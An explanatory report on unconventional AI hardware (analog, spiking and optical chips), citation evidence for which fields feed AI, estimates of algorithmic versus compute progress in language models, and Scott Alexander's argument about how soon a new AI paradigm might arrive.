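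Language models tolerate analog errors less well than this image network did. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 37.98 percent on a reasoning task with hardware noise. Training a small set of added weights to compensate raised the score to 70.74 percent, still about 15 points below the digital model. Size is another obstacle, since a model this large would need more than 300 arrays like the one IBM and Micron built.

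### A 478-fold speed-up

In July 2026 a team led by Peking University announced that its chip had reconstructed the folded surface of the brain's cortex as a 3-D mesh. A neural network deforms a surface in many small steps, and after each one the program estimates the error and adjusts the size of the next step. The chip uses phase-change memristors, memory cells whose conductance depends on how much of the material inside them is crystalline. This conductance drifts over time, which is usually a problem, but the designers controlled the drift precisely and used it in the calculation.

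Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the chip was up to 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor from 2020. The abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 478 times, based on both hardware measurements and simulations. The chip was only 3.8 to 36 times as fast as other chips specialised for this kind of calculation. The A100 was probably a weak baseline, because each step of the calculation has to wait for the one before, and a graphics processor is fast only when it can do many operations at once.

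Large language models are a different kind of work. They need billions of weights, while the arrays on this chip occupy 0.28 square millimetres. Even a program that included the chip's task would gain less than 478-fold, since the rest of the program would run no faster. If a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 478, a program that spends half its time on the task becomes twice as fast, and one that spends 90 percent of its time on it becomes 9.8 times as fast.

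Headline figures can also refer to chips that don't exist yet. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) describes an earlier analog device, and the thousandfold speed depends on future improvements.

### Chips that wait for events

Spiking chips imitate how neurons signal. An artificial neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, and when the total passes a threshold, it sends a pulse, or spike, to other neurons and resets the total. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three spikes arrive with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The total rises to 0.4, then 0.7, then 1.2, so the neuron fires after the third. Between spikes, the neuron does almost nothing and uses little energy. Each neuron's weights are stored next to the circuit that uses them, so the chip also avoids most of the work of moving data to and from memory.

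In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a 370-million-weight language model to Intel's research chip Loihi 2. They chose a recurrent model in which each weight in a large matrix is either zero, one positive value shared across that matrix, or the negative of that value, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. They compared it with transformers of similar size running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small graphics processor for robots and other devices.

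| Generating text, 1,000-token sequences | Tokens per second | Energy per token (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 |
| 400-million-weight transformer on the Jetson | 14.9 | 719 |
| 500-million-weight transformer on the Jetson | 14.0 | 785 |

The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary version, and they compare different models as well as different chips. The 500-million-weight transformer averaged 51.1 percent on six language tests, against 39.6 percent for the recurrent model. The comparison also covers only one text at a time, which suits Loihi. When the same recurrent model read long inputs on an H100, it processed nearly 13 times as many tokens per second as on Loihi and used about a quarter of the energy per token.

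A twofold energy saving may not last long either. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the performance per watt of Nvidia's data-centre chips has improved by 55 percent a year. If the Jetson line improved at that rate, it would catch up in about a year and a half.

A later paper, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tries to increase the lead by reducing the number of operations the chip performs. Each layer learns a threshold and sets every signal smaller than that to zero, so the chip can skip the weights that signal would have been multiplied by. This removes 76 percent of the operations, which in the ideal case makes the chip about four times as fast. A graphics processor gains much less, because the zeros fall in irregular places. Richter and colleagues project 37 times the speed of a transformer on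 a small graphics processor, but they calculated this from measurements of the older model and haven't run the new one on the chip.

The largest spiking language models are still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models companies deploy, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The paper predicts that chips for spiking models will be used in the near term to run small models on portable devices.

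### Calculating with light

In one kind of optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents an input, and the fraction of light that a component lets through represents a weight. If a beam of brightness 0.8 passes through a component that lets through half the light, it comes out at 0.4. If a second beam comes out at 0.1, a detector that receives both measures 0.5. Beams of different colours can share one channel, so the processor can do many multiplications at once. A design in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) uses 32 wavelengths and 64 channels.

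Brightness can't be negative, which matters most in training, where errors and gradients have both signs. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, solve this with two wavelengths and two outputs. To multiply −0.6 by a weight of 0.5, their core sends no light at the first wavelength and light of brightness 0.6 at the second. For this weight, a quarter of the second beam goes to output A and three-quarters to output B. A receives 0.15 and B receives 0.45, so subtracting B from A gives −0.3.

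Their core multiplies by a 16 × 16 matrix of weights with about eight bits of precision. They ran BERT-mini, a small transformer with four layers, by cutting larger matrices into pieces of that size. The model sorted news stories into four categories and got 90.5 percent right, against 93.0 percent for the electronic version. Electronic circuits did everything except the matrix multiplications.

Optical processors might become more attractive as models grow. The light energy needed per multiplication falls as the sums get longer, while a digital multiplication uses about the same energy regardless of the sum's length. In *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review preprint, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) cite a projection that plausible optical hardware could run the large language models of the time with about a hundredth of the energy needed by 2023's best digital chips. They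 caution that memory access and conversion between light and electronics could limit the advantage. There is no practical optical memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for weights from electronic memory.

Several firms that set out to compute with light now mostly sell optical links between chips. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents the company's photonic processor, but opens by describing that research as a look ahead and interconnection as the problem to solve today. The German company Q.ANT still sells optical processors. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company demonstrated a language model running on its optical chip and an AMD graphics processor. The optical chip took over an attention layer by calculating a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Q.ANT describes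 the savings in energy and cost only as potential.

### Training a device that nobody can describe exactly

Training is harder to move to these devices than running a trained model, because backpropagation requires knowing exactly what each operation computes. Two copies of the same analog chip differ slightly, and each changes with temperature and time. The backward pass also has to send errors through the same weights in the opposite direction, which many devices can't do.

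The *Nature* version of *Training of physical neural networks*, a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), found that no method for training physical networks had yet scaled to large models while matching the performance of ordinary backpropagation. The simplest approach is to train a digital simulation of the device and then copy the settings over. This works if the simulation is accurate, but small imperfections can spoil the result, and training is no faster because it still runs on a digital computer.

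Physics-aware training uses the device for the forward pass and the simulation only for the backward pass. Suppose engineers believe that a device computes *y* = *w* · *x*, but it actually computes *y* = 0.9 · *w* · *x* + 0.05. The input is 1 and the target is 1. Training on the simulation alone gives *w* = 1, and the real device then outputs 0.95. Physics-aware training starts from that measured output:

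- The error is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05.
- The simulation gives a derivative of 2 × (−0.05) × 1 = −0.1. The true value is −0.09.
- With a step size of 0.5, *w* rises to 1.05, and the device outputs 0.995.
- After one more step it outputs 0.9995.

The derivative was wrong throughout, but it pointed in the right direction, and the program used the measured error to decide when to stop. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced the method. *Training physical networks like neural networks* describes how its inventors used it to train light pulses in a crystal, an electronic oscillator and a vibrating metal plate. The method still needs a reasonable simulation, which is hard to build for a large device. The largest example in the 2024 preprint has 10,000 adjustable settings.

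Other methods need less knowledge of the device but give up something else:

- Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random weights. This avoids reversing the real ones, but accuracy suffers, especially in convolutional and recurrent networks.
- Local learning gives each layer its own goal, so no error has to travel between layers. It has worked in small laboratory experiments.
- Perturbation methods nudge the settings and measure the effect, as finite differences do. They need no simulation at all, but they are slow for large networks.
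- Equilibrium propagation suits devices that settle into a state of lowest energy. The device settles once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states gives the gradient. The hardware has to remember the first state while it produces the second.

Some devices can run backpropagation themselves. Ren and colleagues' optical core used the 1986 method, performing the multiplications for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient. It learned a toy problem, telling whether exactly one of two noisy inputs was "on", with 94 percent accuracy after 80 passes through 200 examples.

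### The case for learning efficiency from the brain

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about 70 researchers and programme managers on what neuroscience could still offer AI. The resulting paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, contrasts the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the brain's power consumption of 20 watts. A brain would take about 285,000 years to use that much energy. It also notes that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while language models need close to the whole internet.

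It attributes the energy problem to computers separating memory from processing and to transformers using all their weights at every step, whereas only a small fraction of the brain's neurons fire at any moment. (Some current transformers use only part of their weights for each token.) It recommends chips for recurrent networks within five years, then 3-D chips that combine memory and processing, and in ten to twenty years a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. To reduce the need for data, it suggests combining fast and slow forms of memory and starting from structured connections instead of random weights, much as genes give an animal's brain a useful layout before it learns anything.

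The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage. Millions of people share the model trained with those 50 gigawatt-hours, but each person has to train their own brain. The child also starts with the results of evolution, and the comparison leaves out the energy that evolution used. Even so, the gap is so large that brains very probably do some things far more efficiently than current computers.

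Knowing this doesn't tell engineers what to copy. A longer report on the same workshop, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, leaves open which components of biology AI needs and whether binary spikes still make sense. The Loihi experiments suggest that they may not. Abreu and colleagues' model sends 16-bit numbers between neurons, and dropping to eight bits lowered its score by up to 10.7 percent. The model keeps memory next to processing, as the brain does, but doesn't use the all-or-nothing spikes that give spiking chips their name. Even without studying brains, engineers had a reason to put memory close to the processor, because they can measure the energy it takes to move data.

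### What would carry over

Training data would be the easiest part to carry over to new hardware. Researchers tested both the optical core and the flash chip on standard text and image datasets assembled for digital computers.

Trained behaviour would carry over to new hardware that still multiplied by weight matrices. Llama 3.1 kept most of its ability on analog hardware after a modest adjustment, and *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents another way to adapt trained language models to such hardware without retraining the whole model. Developers could not load Llama's weights onto a vibrating metal plate, but they could still train a new model to imitate the old model's answers, as they already do when they train small models from large ones.

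Optimization theory has so far carried over to analog hardware. Physics-aware training and equilibrium propagation both use gradient descent, though they obtain the gradient in different ways.

Much of what engineers know about making chips would also remain useful. IBM and Micron bonded a conventional logic chip to a modified flash-memory wafer, and the Peking University team used a 40-nanometre process. Ren and colleagues had to switch from silicon to lithium niobate, but they still made their circuits with photolithography.

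Low-level code is much less likely to survive a change of computing paradigm. To move their model to Loihi, Abreu and colleagues replaced the parts written for graphics processors and wrote a small program for each type of neuron. Moving ordinary projects between graphics processors and Google's chips is far easier, because both kinds of chip do the same digital arithmetic.

Exact numerical methods also need rework. The Loihi model adds a small constant to one quantity to avoid dividing by zero. The original constant, a millionth, rounds to zero on Loihi, where the calculation works in steps of about 0.00024, so the team used a thousandth instead. The change did no harm with 16-bit signals. Analog hardware causes a deeper problem, because the same calculation can give a slightly different answer each time. Strassen's scheme and other methods that subtract large, nearly equal numbers would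 suffer most.

Today's matrix unit designs would lose their value wherever an array of memory cells or a beam of light did the multiplying, and designers would instead need skill in building converters between analog and digital signals. How much value was lost would depend on whether the new devices replaced graphics processors or only assisted them, and most current projects aim to assist. Samsung has already built memory chips with digital arithmetic units next to the stored data. Data can move about four times as fast inside these chips as through their outside connection. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the chips run existing PyTorch programs without modification.

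## Citation counts, progress estimates and forecasts of a new paradigm

Case histories can give a skewed picture of where AI's advances come from, because someone chooses the cases. Citation data cover tens of thousands of papers, and statistical studies of language models try to divide a decade's progress between computing power and better algorithms. Both are also biased, and citation data have particularly large gaps for mathematics and electronics.

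### What language researchers cite

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. A program sorted the cited papers into 23 fields by their titles and abstracts. Computer science received 81.8 percent of the citations, linguistics 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent.

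To measure how widely a field draws on others, Wahle and colleagues square each field's share *p* of the citations and subtract the squares from 1:

diversity = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if all citations go to one field and about 0.96 if all 23 fields get equal shares. The shares above give 1 − 0.818² − 0.076² − 0.028² − 0.026², or about 0.32.

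The abstract reports that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, 0.31 is the value for citations that NLP papers receive, and the index for citations they make falls by only about 0.18. The index declines either way, and the share of NLP's citations going to computer science rose from about 54 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2020.

Part of the change comes from NLP maturing as a field. In 1980 one in twenty citations in NLP papers went to other NLP papers, because there were few to cite. By 2020 the share had risen to two in five, about the average for all 23 fields.

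Linguistics' share of the citations that NLP papers still make outside computer science fell from 60 percent in 2000 to 27 percent in 2020, while the shares of mathematics and psychology grew. Wahle and colleagues think psychology probably gained because NLP researchers now study emotion, behaviour and well-being. If so, many of the citations to psychology concern uses of AI and provide little evidence of whether psychology improved AI's methods.

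### What a reference list leaves out

Mathematics' citation share of less than 3 percent understates how much language models depend on it, because researchers use results found in every textbook, such as Leibniz's chain rule, without citing them. Once a result is built into PyTorch, they may use it without noticing.

Research that reaches AI through purchased hardware is just as hard to see in citation counts. A laboratory buys graphics processors from Nvidia, and its paper may name the chip in the methods, but it doesn't cite the chemists who invented the photoresist used to make that chip.

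Field labels also hide transfers between fields. Rumelhart was a psychologist, but a program that sorts papers by title and abstract would probably class his 1986 article on backpropagation as computer science. Other transfers are indirect. For example, an NLP paper may cite a computer science paper on an optimizer, which in turn cites work in numerical analysis.

Older sources are also dropping out of reference lists. Wahle, Lima Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Citation Amnesia*, studied about 240 million papers in 20 fields. The age of cited work has fallen from its peak by 12.8 percent in NLP and by 5.5 percent in machine learning as a whole. If the average cited paper had been ten years old at the peak, these falls would be about 15 months and 7 months. The falls are modest, but they make a transfer like Muon's, which rests on an iteration from 1933, a little harder to find in citation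 data.

Patents cover hardware better than articles do. In 2016 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used 1.8 million US patents to map which technologies build on which. When patenting grew in the fields that a technology had drawn on between 1975 and 1994, the technology tended to produce more patents after 1995. Upstream fields can therefore help forecasters, but this result is an average over all technologies, from a period before modern AI. Patent citations also miss links that run through purchases, since a patent on a training method need not cite one on the photoresist used to make chips.

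### AI in neuroscience journals

*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) mapped 855,691 papers from neuroscience journals, published between 1970 and 2020. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, and another program reduced these to a point on a flat map, with similar papers close together. Only 26,374 papers, about 3 percent, used terms from AI. More than a third of these dealt with brain networks and neurological disorders such as epilepsy, and 22.5 percent dealt with the mathematical foundations of neural networks.

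Fontaine also measured the distance on the map between each paper and the papers that cite it. Since the 1990s, this distance has mostly been shorter for papers that mention AI than for other papers, so AI methods from one part of neuroscience tend to stay there.

All this concerns the spread of AI within neuroscience, but an AI forecaster needs to know how neuroscience influences AI. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) provide slightly more relevant evidence in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*. They found that AI-related papers in these journals once drew mainly on biomedical fields, but have drawn mainly on technical ones since the 1990s.

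This fits AI Impacts' impression that neuroscience has had minimal influence on AI, but supports it only weakly. Both studies cover only journals, and AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Counting citations is also a poor way to detect rare but important transfers, such as Fukushima's use of Hubel and Wiesel's work, which accounts for only a few references among millions.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

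A language model can improve because its developers train it with more compute or because they use the compute better. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method reaches the old error with a tenth of the compute, its efficiency gain is 10.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

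error = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To allow for better algorithms, they assumed that every weight and every word of text counts for a fixed percentage more each year. On this assumption, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. Since the two gains multiply, we can compare them by counting tenfold steps. Compute grew by six steps and algorithms contributed about 4.3, so compute supplied 58 percent of the total steps.

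Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in error itself, which is harder because the credit depends on the order of the changes. Suppose more compute alone would lower the error by 10 points, a better algorithm alone by 6, and both together by 20. Compute then contributes 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and assigns 12 points to compute and 8 to the algorithm. By this method, scaling up accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models. Larger networks and more text accounted for 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3.

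Such estimates are uncertain because compute and algorithms improved together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly addresses this problem by first measuring the effect of compute among models of different sizes that share a training recipe.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the algorithms directly by undoing a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time. Most of these, including the choice of optimizer, raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent network that language researchers commonly used before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would have given an estimate of 21.7 times.

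They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's lead grew with compute. At the level of compute common in 2023, the trend gives an early transformer design a 352-fold lead over the LSTM. A change in how developers divide compute between network size and training text also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra compute into larger networks, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the network. By 2023 this change gave a factor of 3.7, while improvements that work equally well at every size gave only 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale the two that grow with compute make up 88 percent of the total.

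*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with a formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *T* is training compute, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and min picks the smaller of the two. With *T* = 10 and *A* = 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Improving *A* to 1,000 does not change capability. Raising *T* to 100 increases it to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher who assumed that capability equals *A* × *T* would conclude from this increase that algorithms had become ten times better, even though they had not changed.

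The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer that uses only some of its weights for each token and projected its efficiency as compute grows. Its efficiency seems to improve by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer.

The 352-fold figure rests on a very long extrapolation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 level is about 10²², more than 100,000 times as much. Ho, who led the 2024 study with Besiroglu, also criticizes his own earlier estimate, which assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. He says that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

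Data also complicates both studies' estimates. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call better algorithms is better training text. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their models were small, and they suspect that large networks depend less on carefully selected text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

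### How far the estimates disagree

Some researchers estimate much higher rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model appears. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Source | What it estimates | Efficiency gain per year |
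|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, small models | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training gains they could account for, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including later stages | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Training, to catch up with an existing model | 16–60× |

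The figures in the middle rows are similar but measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck. A forecaster can reasonably rely on severalfold gains per year, but not on any particular number.

### The weight of electronics

If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, they come from both electronics and algorithms, and no formula can divide the credit between the two. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from about a decade of better algorithms. By comparison, hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold in ten.

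Chips determine how much it costs to scale up, but compute also grows because investors have given developers more to spend. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper computing accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute since 2020.

A shortage of chips or money would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed algorithms for large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

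The experiments agree with the case histories on two points. The transformer, which suits graphics processors well, gains most from more of them, and changing the optimizer brings about as large a gain as careful tests found for Muon.

The estimates start in 2012, so they are of little use for judging the contribution of older mathematics or neuroscience. Backpropagation and the idea of adjustable weights were already in the baseline and get no credit, much as Project HINDSIGHT gave none to science from before the Second World War. Hernandez and Brown discuss a related problem in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that training an image-recognition network to the level of the 2012 ImageNet winner took 44 times less compute by 2019. But the advances that first made such a network possible contributed far more, because without them no practical amount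 of compute would have been enough.

### The argument that a new paradigm need not mean delay

Some people who doubt that AI will soon match human abilities say that it first needs a new paradigm. Scott Alexander replied to them in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The rest of his argument has five premises:

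1. AGI would share ancestors with today's models. It would very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually place the wrong turn at the transformer or the language model. The missing advance is therefore about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.
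2. The time since the last advance of that size is a guide to the wait for the next one.
3. Discoveries may get harder, but the number of researchers grows and makes up for it.
4. A new paradigm would inherit existing compute. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, which developers have now done.
5. Developers won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying out ideas that they already have, and progress will resume where it left off.

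Alexander concludes that even the critics should see a 25 percent chance that the missing advance arrives within three to five years.

### Where the nine years come from

The second premise is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander explains it with two geysers in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A passer-by who learns that one geyser last erupted ten minutes ago can expect another eruption soon, but if the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in its final hour of quiet would be an extraordinary coincidence.

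To turn this into a formula, let *a* be the years since the last advance and *T* the unknown years until the next. The share of the gap that has already passed is *a*/(*a* + *T*). If today is a random moment in the gap, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds *t* years when the share is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

chance of waiting more than *t* years = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

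Setting this to one half gives *t* = *a*, the median wait. Setting it to three quarters gives *t* = *a*/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that the advance comes sooner than that. The formula also gives the 22 percent chance (1 − 7/9) that Alexander's earlier essay assigns to a seven-year-old trend ending within two years.

The table applies it to four of the landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
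|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander gives the figures for the transformer and deep learning only up to the median. The last column follows from the same formula, so anyone who accepts his three-year figure must also accept a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years. He calls Lindy's Law a useful upper bound on the wait because research is speeding up, but the formula sets no upper limit.

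The choice of landmark matters even more, since it moves the median from 2 years to 59. Alexander defends his choice by pointing to what critics say is wrong with language models, but not all of those critics would accept this. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI has to keep learning while people use it, and that developers would have to train for this from the start because they can't add it to a model trained to imitate text. It isn't obvious which row of the table such a change belongs in.

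Lindy's Law also assumes that we know nothing else, and Alexander recommends it only for "conditions of true ignorance". If advances came at random but at a steady rate, the time since the last one would not affect the chance of another. On his list, neural networks, multilayer networks, deep learning and the transformer come about 20 years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of another advance within three years is 14 percent, a little over half his figure. But his list is short, and the number of researchers has grown enormously, so the true chance could be higher.

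His calculation also treats the missing advance as a single event. If AGI needed two advances of the transformer's size and they arrived independently, the chance of getting both within three years would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because the same researchers and funding would be behind both, and success with one might speed up the other. If any one of several advances were enough, the chance would be higher than 25 percent.

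The wait could also be shorter because the successor to the transformer may already exist. People often recognise a paradigm years after somebody publishes it, as happened with backpropagation.

### Whether a new paradigm would inherit the compute

Past delays give some support to the inheritance premise. Slow processors and a shortage of labelled images held back convolutional networks for many years, whereas a new method today could run in huge data centres that already exist. If its advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, developers could get the full benefit almost at once.

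The premise depends on the new method suiting existing chips. If the method used only 5 percent of a graphics processor's top speed, where a transformer uses 50 percent, it would have a tenth as much useful compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, making up that difference would take about a year and a half, and making up a hundredfold difference would take about three years. If the method needed analog devices, nobody could run it at scale until manufacturers had built them, although the data centres' buildings and power supply would still be useful.

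Developers also have to recognize the right idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm that works well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than its rivals. Finding it could take many expensive experiments, so Alexander's "few months of confusion" seems optimistic. Backpropagation took years to be widely adopted, and lack of compute wasn't the main obstacle. But AI had far fewer researchers then, and they weren't urgently looking for a new method.

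The search for alternatives to scaling may already have started. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet network, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026. If he is right, developers will look for alternatives before scaling fails, which would shorten any gap in progress.

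### A published opposing view

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, replied "Probably so" to an earlier essay by Alexander. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forecast, sets out a similar position in more detail. It predicts that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. According to the forecast, larger models will bring only subtle gains, and training by trial and reward will work where a program can easily check the answers but won't carry over to other areas. It also predicts that AGI will need a different approach, which could be anything from a slight change to the transformer to something completely new.

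*A Bear Case* gives a rough guess of 5 to 15 years for the wait, which overlaps heavily with Alexander's range. The two disagree mainly about what happens before the new paradigm arrives. Alexander would extrapolate from the current rate of progress, because he expects any successor to continue the trend. *A Bear Case* expects current methods to produce useful tools, and progress to jump suddenly when somebody finds the missing idea, so today's trend would be a poor guide to the date.

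The essay names AI solving mathematics as one development that might invalidate its predictions, but describes it as unlikely. It also predicts that reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading. OpenAI's models have since settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, a problem that had occupied mathematicians for more than fifty years, so the essay clearly underestimated current methods. Its claim about areas where results are hard to check has held up better so far. Mathematics is the best possible case for training with automatic rewards, because a computer can check a proof line by line, so success there is weak evidence about work that no program can grade.
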